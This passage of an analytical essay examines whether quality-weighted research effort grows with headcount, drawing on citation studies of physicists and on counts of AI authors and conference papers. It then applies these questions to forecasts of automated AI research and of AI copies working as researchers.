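Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected to using citations. In *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), they found that very little of the influence on a paper appears in its references. Kretschmer and Müller quote their estimate of about 15%. In *Testing the Ortega hypothesis* (1987), the MacRobertses concluded that the findings about elites were artifacts of faulty data and recommended suspending any policy based on them. Cole and Cole (1987) replied in the same journal, under the same main title. In an earlier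 letter, the Coles had divided their critics' complaints into two groups: that citations measure quality poorly, and that the data did not justify the conclusion about the size of science.

Missing citations matter most if they would have gone to different people than the recorded ones. Suppose references capture 15% of the influence on a paper. If the other 85% comes from the same mix of people, the top nine departments still account for 60% of the total. If that 85% comes equally from all physicists, the departments' share falls to 27%, not far above their 21% share of the profession. Their share could also be higher than 60%, because scientists often use famous results without citing them.

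Kretschmer and Müller's own results suggest that less prominent researchers also build on one another's work. They studied four journals in philosophy, psychiatry, physics and social psychology. In the first three, authors cited people with a similar number of publications more often than chance would predict. An elite could still receive most of the citations, but this pattern makes it harder to assume that everyone else is dispensable.

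### Physicists hired during a boom and a slump

In *Little science, big science revisited*, Stephen Cole and Gary Meyer later tested what happens when the number of scientists changes. They counted the new assistant professors in American physics departments that granted PhDs, for each year from 1963 to 1975. The number rose sharply in the early 1960s and then fell sharply. For each year's recruits, they calculated the share whose published work was cited at least once in the first three years after appointment.

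If departments hire the ablest candidates first, this share should fall when they hire more people and rise when they hire fewer. Suppose 50 of 100 recruits meet the standard, and the number who meet it grows as the square root of the number hired. Then about 71 of 200 recruits (35%) would meet it, compared with about 35 of 50 (71%).

Cole and Meyer instead found that the share stayed relatively constant. They concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute to the advance of knowledge is a linear function of the number who enter science, which means a growth exponent of 1. They said this contradicted Price and did not support Cole's 1972 suggestion that science could shrink without slowing down.

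The slump makes the result more convincing. Rising citation rates could have hidden a fall in the quality of recruits during the boom. But in the slump, higher citation rates and a return to hiring only the best candidates should both have raised the share of recruits with a citation, so a constant share is hard to reconcile with Price's claim. Cole and Meyer also limited their count to two leading journals, *Physical Review* and *Physical Review Letters*, because journals founded during the period would have added citations.

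Phelan and Cole (2000), in *Explaining International Differences in Scientific Productivity*, attribute the constant share to candidates' own choices. As jobs became scarcer, physics became a less attractive career, and both strong and weak candidates stayed away. In the selection model, this means the pool of candidates grew and shrank with the number of jobs. If that is right, the result might not apply to a field that creates more jobs without making them attractive.

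The share could also have stayed constant for reasons unrelated to the pool. Departments may have been unable to tell which candidates would do the best work, so a large intake would have had the same proportion of strong candidates as a small one. Or recruits' chances of being cited may have depended mostly on the time, equipment and colleagues that came with the job. In either case, the number of physicists doing useful work would have grown in proportion to the number hired.

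Many recruits did not reach even the low standard of one citation in three years. Of the assistant professors hired from 1963 to 1965, 45% received no citations over 11 years. The study divided those years into four periods, and only 25% of the professors received five or more citations for work from any one of them.

Even if the share of recruits who meet this standard appears constant, the share of the very best could have changed substantially. Suppose ability follows a bell curve, half of recruits meet the standard, and hiring more people lowers average ability by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who meet the standard then falls only from 50% to 46%, but the share more than three standard deviations above the old average falls by 28%. The four-point fall would be hard to detect, because departments hired about 280 people a year from 1963 to 1965, and with that many recruits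 random variation alone would typically change the share by about three percentage points.

About one person in 740 is that far above average, so the three years of recruits would include about one such person. A study of this size cannot show whether such people became rarer.

The study also covers only one field in one country. An expanding physics department can attract able students who would otherwise have studied chemistry or engineering, but moving students between fields does not make science as a whole larger. Cole and Meyer's result could therefore be correct for physics even if Ekerdt and Wu are right that the average ability of all American researchers fell by about half.

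### Countries with more scientists

Phelan and Cole compared countries by a stricter standard, counting only articles with at least 40 citations, when most articles receive one or two at most. They found a moderate positive correlation between the number of scientists per capita and the number of these articles per scientist. The correlation should have been negative if countries with more scientists had begun to hire weaker candidates. Phelan and Cole concluded that countries generally have enough untrained talent to expand science without lowering its quality.

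This comparison avoids some of the problems with citation thresholds because it does not apply the same threshold to papers from different decades. But countries with many scientists per head also tend to be rich, and they can attract talented people from countries with fewer jobs. Such migration improves science in one country at another's expense, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if every country expanded its scientific workforce at once.

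Funding differences seem a less likely explanation. Phelan and Cole found no significant relationship between non-salary funding per scientist and the number of highly cited articles. Countries with less money tended to specialize in cheaper subjects, such as mathematics and theoretical physics.

The link between the number of scientists and good research also had exceptions. India, China, Egypt, Romania and Nigeria had many scientists but produced little highly cited work. Phelan and Cole suggest that low national wealth, research on regional topics or a bias towards Western science might explain this. Such a bias would make citations a poor way to compare the quality of scientists across countries, even within a single year.

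### Changes in concentration over time

Under Price's law, the core's share of all authors shrinks as 1/√N, so output should become more unequal as a field grows. Under the N/k ranking, the top 1% of authors produce 53% of the output in a field of 10,000 and 68% in a field of a million. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.80 to 0.86. This measure of inequality is 0 when all authors produce the same amount and approaches 1 when one author produces everything. If newcomers instead have the same distribution of output as existing authors, both the top 1%'s share and the Gini coefficient stay about the same as a large field grows.

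Studies of individual scientists give some evidence of rising concentration. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, found that the most cited 1% of scientists increased their share of citations from 14% to 21% between 2000 and 2015. This share was much lower, and rose much faster, than Price's law would predict. With several million authors, the N/k ranking would give the top 1% about 70% of citations, and doubling the number of authors would add only about one percentage point to that share.

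Nielsen and Andersen note that the rise coincided with more collaboration. When every co-author gets full credit for a paper, scientists who join more and larger teams can receive more citations without doing more research.

*Top performers and top journals* (2026) weighted publications by scientists in Poland by journal prestige and found that the concentration of output among authors had been largely stable. In several fields, including medicine and physics, the most productive tenth of authors often accounted for more than half of the weighted total. Their share did increase after 2010 in physics, engineering and energy research.

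Citations to individual papers show the opposite trend from the one Nielsen and Andersen found. James Evans reported in 2008 that putting journals online had concentrated citations on fewer papers. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) used a much longer series and found instead that citations had become less concentrated. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière also found a decline in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (2023). They attribute it mainly to a fall in the number of papers that nobody cites, which they link to the growing importance of Asia and Europe.

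When fewer papers go uncited, citations can become less concentrated even if the most successful papers receive as many as before. Suppose the top ten of 100 papers share 100 citations, the next 40 share another 100, and the remaining 50 have none. If each uncited paper then receives one citation, the top ten's share of all citations falls from 50% to 40%.

Citations can also become more equal among papers while becoming less equal among scientists. Suppose ten papers have ten citations each. If one scientist is an author of five of them and ten others are authors of one each, the first scientist has 50 citations and each of the others has 10. Both trends are evidence against a simple version of Price's law in which concentration always rises at the rate predicted from growth in numbers. But neither trend measures how many scientists are above a fixed standard, so neither can settle the growth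 claim.

Changes in who publishes make these trends harder to interpret. An influx of students who each write one paper can change the measured inequality even if everyone already in the field works as before. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), a study of author growth and widening gaps in computer science, addresses this by grouping authors by percentile of output in 2018–2020, then comparing the members of each group who published in both 2021 and 2025. This can show whether gaps between established researchers are widening, but the groups' original sizes don't measure how many researchers are strong, because the percentile cutoffs determine those sizes.

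### Falling output per researcher

Some economists measure progress per researcher without trying to identify the best researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity was falling everywhere they looked.

Weaker recruits, duplicated work or harder problems could each explain why a doubling now takes 18 times as many chip researchers. The average researcher might contribute one-eighteenth as much as before. Eighteen equally able teams, working in secret for rival companies, might each solve the same problem separately. Or each doubling might now require solving 18 problems of the same kind instead of one.

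The causes can also combine. If average ability had halved, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate for American researchers in general, that would explain a factor of two and leave a factor of nine to be explained by duplication and harder problems. Even if quality-weighted effort had grown only as the square root of headcount, an eighteenfold rise in researchers would have increased it by a factor of 4.2. Each doubling would still take 4.2 times as much quality-weighted effort as before, so the strong form of the growth claim cannot explain the whole decline.

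Problems may become harder partly because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. *As Science Evolves* calls this the burden of knowledge. Journals published 941,000 articles in 2006, and those articles cited about 4.4 million different earlier ones. The number of publications has grown by an average of 5.5% a year, so it doubles about every 13 years. If researchers spend the same amount of time reading, each knows a shrinking fraction of the literature.

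New researchers might then look weaker than their predecessors even if they are just as able. Someone who has to study for ten years before making a discovery has less time to make others than someone who could start after five. Judging researchers by a fixed standard of discoveries, rather than of ability, would therefore make it look as if strong researchers had become rarer.

The decline in output per researcher also depends on what counts as a unit of progress. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 components on a chip is one doubling, and so is going from 1 million to 2 million, but the second adds a thousand times as many components. Output per researcher can therefore fall when measured in doublings even while it rises when measured in components.

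The blog essay *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) argues that we should by default expect constant progress from exponentially growing inputs. In its hypothetical example, psychology began with ten researchers who made ten revolutionary discoveries in a generation. The field now has about 100,000 experimental psychologists, but it would be strange to expect them to make 100,000 equally important discoveries in the next generation. On this view, falling output per researcher is normal and does not by itself indicate a shortage of talent.

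Cole and Meyer's study is a better test of the quality of recruits than Bloom and colleagues' because it compares people hired only a few years apart. Physicists who started in 1965 and 1970 faced similar problems and had similar amounts to learn. Bloom and colleagues compare researchers across decades, during which the problems, the literature and the size of the workforce all changed.

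## How much has AI research effort grown since 2012, weighted by quality?

The number of AI researchers has grown by a factor of 3 to 46 since about 2012, depending on who is counted. If quality-weighted effort grew as the square root of headcount, it rose by a factor of 1.7 to 6.8. The main counts of AI researchers apply no fixed standard of quality, so they cannot be used to determine which growth exponent is right. The closest substitute for such a standard is a count of very prolific authors, whose number grew almost as fast as the workforce or faster.

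### Counts of authors, conference papers and staff

The fastest long-run growth appears on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. *Behind the Paper Explosion* counted the distinct authors there each year. Its growth rates imply that the number of AI authors rose about 46-fold between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, or 34% a year. "AI" here covers eight arXiv categories, including machine learning, computer vision and robotics.

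Part of that rise comes from existing researchers starting to use arXiv. Between 2010 and 2023, the yearly number of computer science papers grew 12.3-fold on arXiv but only doubled in DBLP, an index of computer science journals and conference proceedings.

The two sources together allow a rough correction. The growth factor for AI authors on arXiv was 3.2 times that for all computer science authors there. In DBLP, the number of computer science authors increased by about 7% a year, which would be a factor of 2.4 over the same 13 years. If that rate holds for computer science as a whole, the number of AI authors grew by a factor of about 7.7, or 17% a year. This assumes that AI researchers adopted arXiv no faster than other computer scientists. If they adopted it faster, the true growth was lower.

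A broader definition of AI gives even slower growth. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, English-language AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, a 2.5-fold increase. The report does not track the number of authors, which has generally grown faster than the number of papers. With each paper divided equally among its authors, papers per author fell by about 10% in AI on arXiv and by 19% in DBLP. Applying these declines to the AI Index figures suggests that the number of authors roughly tripled.

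The AI Index also reports about 523,000 "top AI authors and inventors" in 21 countries in 2025, excluding China. That total includes people who released datasets or models, and only 42% of the people counted in the United States have a PhD. By comparison, about 309,000 people worldwide posted a computer science paper on arXiv that year.

Records from the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) cover a narrower group. The number of distinct people submitting papers to ICLR rose 25-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 50% a year. But ICLR was still small in 2017 and grew faster than its rivals, so this overstates the growth of the field. According to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), the number of papers at ICLR grew 11-fold between 2017 and 2024, while the number at NeurIPS grew sixfold.

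NeurIPS grew from 412 papers in 2014 to 4,036 in 2024, a factor of 9.8. The number of authors probably grew by more, because author lists became longer. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the average number of authors per NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024.

Conference attendance is a less useful measure of research effort. In 2025, 26,380 people attended NeurIPS, 11,040 attended ICLR and 8,000 attended ICML, according to Stanford HAI. These totals include online participants, some people go to several conferences, and not everyone who attends does research.

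*Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which uses data going back further, found 194 AI authors in 2000 and nearly 54,000 in 2019. That is also growth of 34% a year. The count for 2000 is so low that it probably misses many people working in the field at the time, so this rate is likely too high.

The most relevant researchers for forecasts of advanced AI may be those at the companies that build the leading systems. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled headcounts for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their source, the business database PitchBook, does not separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff, so they assumed that the mix stayed constant. If the research share fell, this assumption would overstate the growth in research staff. For example,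 a company that grew from 100 people to 3,000 while its research staff grew from 80 to 1,000 would have 30 times as many employees but only 12.5 times as many research staff.

Counts based on papers are a poor substitute for company data because most of the authors they include do not build notable AI models. Among AI publications with a known affiliation, academia produced 68% in 2024 and industry 11.5%. Yet in 2025 industry produced 87 of the 95 AI models that Epoch AI classed as notable, and academia produced one.

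### Was the growth exponential?

The number of NeurIPS papers rose by 49% in 2018, 14% in 2022 and 25% in 2024, whereas exactly exponential growth would add the same percentage every year. Over longer periods the rate was steadier, at 28% a year from 2014 to 2019 and 23% a year from 2019 to 2024. ICLR's growth slowed from 51% a year in 2017–2020 to 35% a year in 2020–2024.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) describes an acceleration at five AI conferences after 2022, noting that the increase in a single year exceeded the total number of papers in 2017. The conferences grew from about 2,445 papers in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, an average of 30% a year. Steady growth at that rate would also have added more than 2,445 papers a year from 2023 onwards, so increases of that size do not show that the growth rate rose.

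Author and publication counts suggest that growth has slowed somewhat. The number of computer science authors on arXiv grew by an average of 23% a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, but by 19% a year from 2021 to 2025. The number of publications in the AI Index grew by about 9% a year from 2013 to 2024, but by 6.3% in the final year.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 leading AI conferences and reports that the number of authors began to rise in 2015 and peaked in 2023. One lower year after the peak is weak evidence of a turning point, because some AI conferences meet only every other year. NeurIPS and ICLR both grew in 2024.

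Growth since 2012 was therefore approximately exponential, though most of these series have recently grown more slowly than their long-run average. Davidson assumes growth of 11% a year until 2036, which is between the latest growth rates for AI publications and for arXiv authors.

### Growth in effort under different exponents

The table applies the three growth cases to five of these series. The logarithmic case assumes that the field starts with 10,000 people and that every newcomer ranks below everyone already there.

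| Series | Period | Growth a year | Headcount, or effort if β = 1 | Effort if β = 1/2 | Effort if logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index (authors estimated from papers) | 2013–2024 | 11% | 3.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| arXiv AI authors, corrected using DBLP | 2011–2024 | 17% | 7.7 times | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| NeurIPS papers | 2014–2024 | 26% | 9.8 times | 3.1 times | 1.2 times |
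| ICLR submitters | 2017–2025 | 50% | 25 times | 5.0 times | 1.3 times |
| arXiv AI authors, uncorrected | 2011–2024 | 34% | 46 times | 6.8 times | 1.4 times |

The choice of headcount series affects the estimated growth in effort at least as much as the choice between β = 1 and β = 1/2. Applying β = 1/2 to the uncorrected count of arXiv authors gives nearly the same increase in effort as applying β = 1 to the corrected count. An estimate of β is therefore of little use unless we know which headcount it applies to.

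The corrected arXiv series seems the most reasonable of the five for AI research as a whole. It corrects for the growing use of arXiv and, unlike the ICLR series, does not depend on a single conference. Under this series, effort grew 17% a year if β is 1 and about 8% a year if β is 1/2.

The exponent also affects how much of all AI research is recent. If headcount had always grown by 17% a year, 87% of all researcher-years up to 2024 would fall in the last 13 years. If quality-weighted effort had grown as the square root of headcount, 64% of that effort would fall in those years.

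Earlier growth was probably slower. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) found that the number of distinct computer science authors rose by 10.6% a year up to 2012, from 4,865 to 35,725. If AI grew at that rate before 2011 and by 17% a year afterwards, the shares would fall to 81% of researcher-years and 53% of square-root effort, which would place nearly half of square-root effort before the boom.

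### Who entered the field

*Behind the Paper Explosion* found that about three-quarters of the people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere.

The mix of new AI researchers has shifted towards people with less relevant experience. Between 2010 and 2024, the yearly number of entrants with earlier computer science publications grew by a factor of 6.9. The number with publications only in other fields grew by a factor of 19.9, and the number with no known publications grew by a factor of 20.9.

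Established scientists from other fields could raise the average quality of AI researchers, but few of those who moved into AI in 2024 came from the subjects closest to it. Of the 26,104 people who arrived from outside computer science that year, 40% had published mainly in the life sciences or medicine and 35% in engineering. Less than 12%, or about 3,000 people, came from physics, astronomy or mathematics. Some of the medical researchers may have contributed data or clinical expertise to one paper without becoming AI researchers.

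Turnover was also high. More than half of the people who posted computer science papers in 2021 posted none in 2025, and about two-thirds of the 2025 authors had arrived since 2021. When credit for joint papers is split equally among their authors, the new arrivals averaged 0.33 papers each in 2025, compared with 0.99 for those who posted in both years.

This three-to-one gap does not show that recruits were less able than earlier ones, because new researchers need time to mature and the experienced group excludes many less productive authors who left within four years. The experienced group's average output had also risen 41% since 2021. That nearly offset the newcomers' low output, so the average for all authors fell by only 1%.

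More than 90% of people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022 had an established co-author on their first paper. Of those, 71% published again within three years, compared with 52% of people whose co-authors were all newcomers. Established researchers may choose more promising students, so the difference does not measure the effect of their help.

Migration between countries affects individual employers but not the world total. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. American laboratories may therefore have a smaller pool to hire from even as the field grows worldwide.

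### Evidence on strong researchers

The simplest way to weight researchers is by how many papers they write. If each author gets an equal share of a joint paper, the field's weighted effort equals its number of papers. On this measure, β was about 0.97 for AI on arXiv, 0.99 for submissions to ICLR and 0.75 for all computer science in DBLP. All three are well above 1/2, but the measure counts a routine paper as much as a major discovery.

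Counting prolific authors is a slightly better test, because the threshold can stay the same every year. *Behind the Paper Explosion* identified authors with more than four papers in a year, again counting only their share of joint work. The average computer science paper on arXiv has nearly five authors, so passing this threshold typically means appearing on about 20 papers. In 2025, 2,512 people passed it.

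The study's averages also give an upper bound on how many people reached that level in 2021. Prolific authors produced the equivalent of about 5,500 papers that year, and each produced more than four, so there were fewer than 1,375 of them. If they averaged 6.9 papers each, as the 2025 group did, there were about 800.

The number of prolific authors therefore grew by a factor of at least 1.8, and probably about 3, while the total number of authors doubled. Under the square-root law, the number of prolific authors would have grown by a factor of only 1.4. The implied β is at least 0.88 and may be well above 1.

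This is evidence against the growth claim only if publishing many papers is a good guide to research quality. Someone can reach 20 papers a year by running a large laboratory. That threshold may also have become easier to reach because AI writing tools came into wide use after 2022. The count covers only four years and includes all of computer science.

Only 242 of these 2,512 people were newcomers who had posted no computer science paper in 2021. Most of the rest were already active in 2021 and then increased their output. A count in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how many of the latest recruits will eventually become strong researchers.

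*Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) found a similar rise in prolific authors at ICLR, where the share of authors with more than five submissions increased significantly in 2023. It credited each joint paper only to its most prolific author, and it counted submissions, which meet a lower standard than accepted papers.

Output on arXiv has become more unequal than growth in the number of authors alone can explain. Under the N/k ranking, doubling the number of authors from 2021 to 2025 would have raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, by about 1%, but it rose by 11%. Inequality also increased among people who had published similar amounts before 2021. Unequal use of AI tools or larger teams may have contributed.

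One of the AI Index's two measures that come closer to quality is its yearly list of the 100 most cited AI papers. Because the list always has 100 entries, it cannot show whether strong work became more common. Industry's contribution fell from 17 papers in 2021 to six in 2024, even as companies came to produce nearly all notable models, so citation counts leave out much of what company researchers do.

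The other is Epoch AI's list of notable models, which grew from 33 in 2014 to 95 in 2025, a factor of 2.9. β for notable models was about 1/3 if headcount rose at the uncorrected arXiv rate, and about 1 if headcount roughly tripled, as the AI Index suggests. Even this list has no fixed standard, because a model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, which gets harder each year. Training a notable model also takes much more computing power than in 2014, so the number of notable models depends on budgets as well as talent.

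If strong researchers are becoming scarce, the pay of the best should rise faster than that of ordinary researchers. Whitfill and Wu collected wages at the four companies, but only up to 2024 and only as averages or as estimates for mid-level scientists, so their data cannot show whether the gap is widening. A widening gap would not prove scarcity either, since top pay can also rise because the work has become more valuable, even if the supply of strong researchers keeps pace with headcount.

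### How forecasts measure research effort

Models of AI progress usually give all researchers equal weight instead of adjusting for quality. A prominent example is the model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper examines whether AI systems that had taken over AI research could keep improving their own software at an accelerating pace without more computer hardware.

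Whether software progress speeds up or slows down once AI does the research depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in capability or efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. At that point, each doubling of the software amounts to a doubling of the research workforce, so successive doublings take less time if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1.

To estimate r from history, Forethought relied mainly on work by Epoch AI that measured effort by the number of researchers. This gave a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought acknowledges that average researcher quality might have changed over the period. After allowing for new capabilities and the limits of fixed hardware, it settled on a range of roughly 0.5 to 2 for r.

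If researchers' average ability fell, measuring effort by headcount would make the estimate of r too low. Suppose β was 1/2, so that headcount had to double twice for quality-weighted effort to double once. If r was 1.4 when measured against headcount, software would have doubled 2.8 times for each doubling of quality-weighted effort, so the true r would be 2.8. Weaker new recruits would therefore make an acceleration more likely in this model, because less effort would have produced the same progress.

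That adjustment is valid only if weaker recruits were the cause. If researchers were as able as before but often duplicated one another's work, and AI systems would duplicate work to the same extent, the measured value of 1.4 already includes the effect and needs no correction. The two explanations imply different forecasts, but output data cannot distinguish between them.

Whitfill and Wu also treat labour as uniform, which they list as a limitation. They estimated whether computing power can substitute for researchers, and got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the baseline version, computing power and researchers are good substitutes. The other version measures computing power by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest systems. In that version, researchers and experiments are strong complements, so more of one is of little use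 without more of the other.

If the second version is right, the growth exponent also depends on computing power. A company that doubles its number of researchers without being able to run more experiments will get less from each of them, however able, and their low output would look like a shortage of talent.

### AI systems as researchers

A measure of research effort that continues into 2025 and 2026 has to include AI systems, because a count of people misses any research that AI does. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. They considered this very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, so they also ran their analysis without the 2024 data.

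Neither of Price's claims applies to copies of one model. Identical copies given the same resources contribute about the same amount on average, so half the output of a million copies would come from about half a million of them, not a thousand. Quality also doesn't fall as the number of copies rises, because the millionth is as able as the first. So the selection effect that could hold β below 1 for people doesn't apply to copies.

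In its simplest model, Forethought assumes that all AI researchers are equally productive. It estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading AI system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of that system, and expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. It also estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people work on AI software, most of them not on the most advanced systems.

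Forethought recognizes that the number of copies of an AI model can greatly overstate their research effort. An early system might need thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of thought by a human expert. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Copies need a quality weight, as people do, but all copies of a model share the same weight, which changes when a new model replaces it.

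*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accounts for quality in its estimate that research effort by AI systems is growing at least 25-fold a year. It multiplies a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the number of AI copies, based on the computing power available to run them, by a tenfold yearly increase in their quality, based on effective training compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. Most of the estimated growth therefore depends on the assumption that research ability rises in proportion to effective training compute, which is much harder to check than the number of copies.

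Duplicated work could still limit how much a large population of copies speeds up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with an exponent, λ, as economists do for human researchers. If λ is 1/2, the speed of research grows only with the square root of the number of copies, even though every copy is equally good.

Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they have the same training and may favour the same ideas. Suppose there are 1,000 promising problems and every copy prefers the same 100. However many copies there are, they will solve at most 100 problems. But a single organization running all the copies could assign each one a different problem, so 1,000 copies would cover all 1,000 problems.

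The same paper assumes that research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and that only humans can do some of them. In the extreme case, every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. If people had spent a tenth of their time on tasks that AI cannot do, handing everything else to AI would let them complete up to ten times as many projects. After that, more copies of the AI would add nothing until AI could do some of the remaining tasks.
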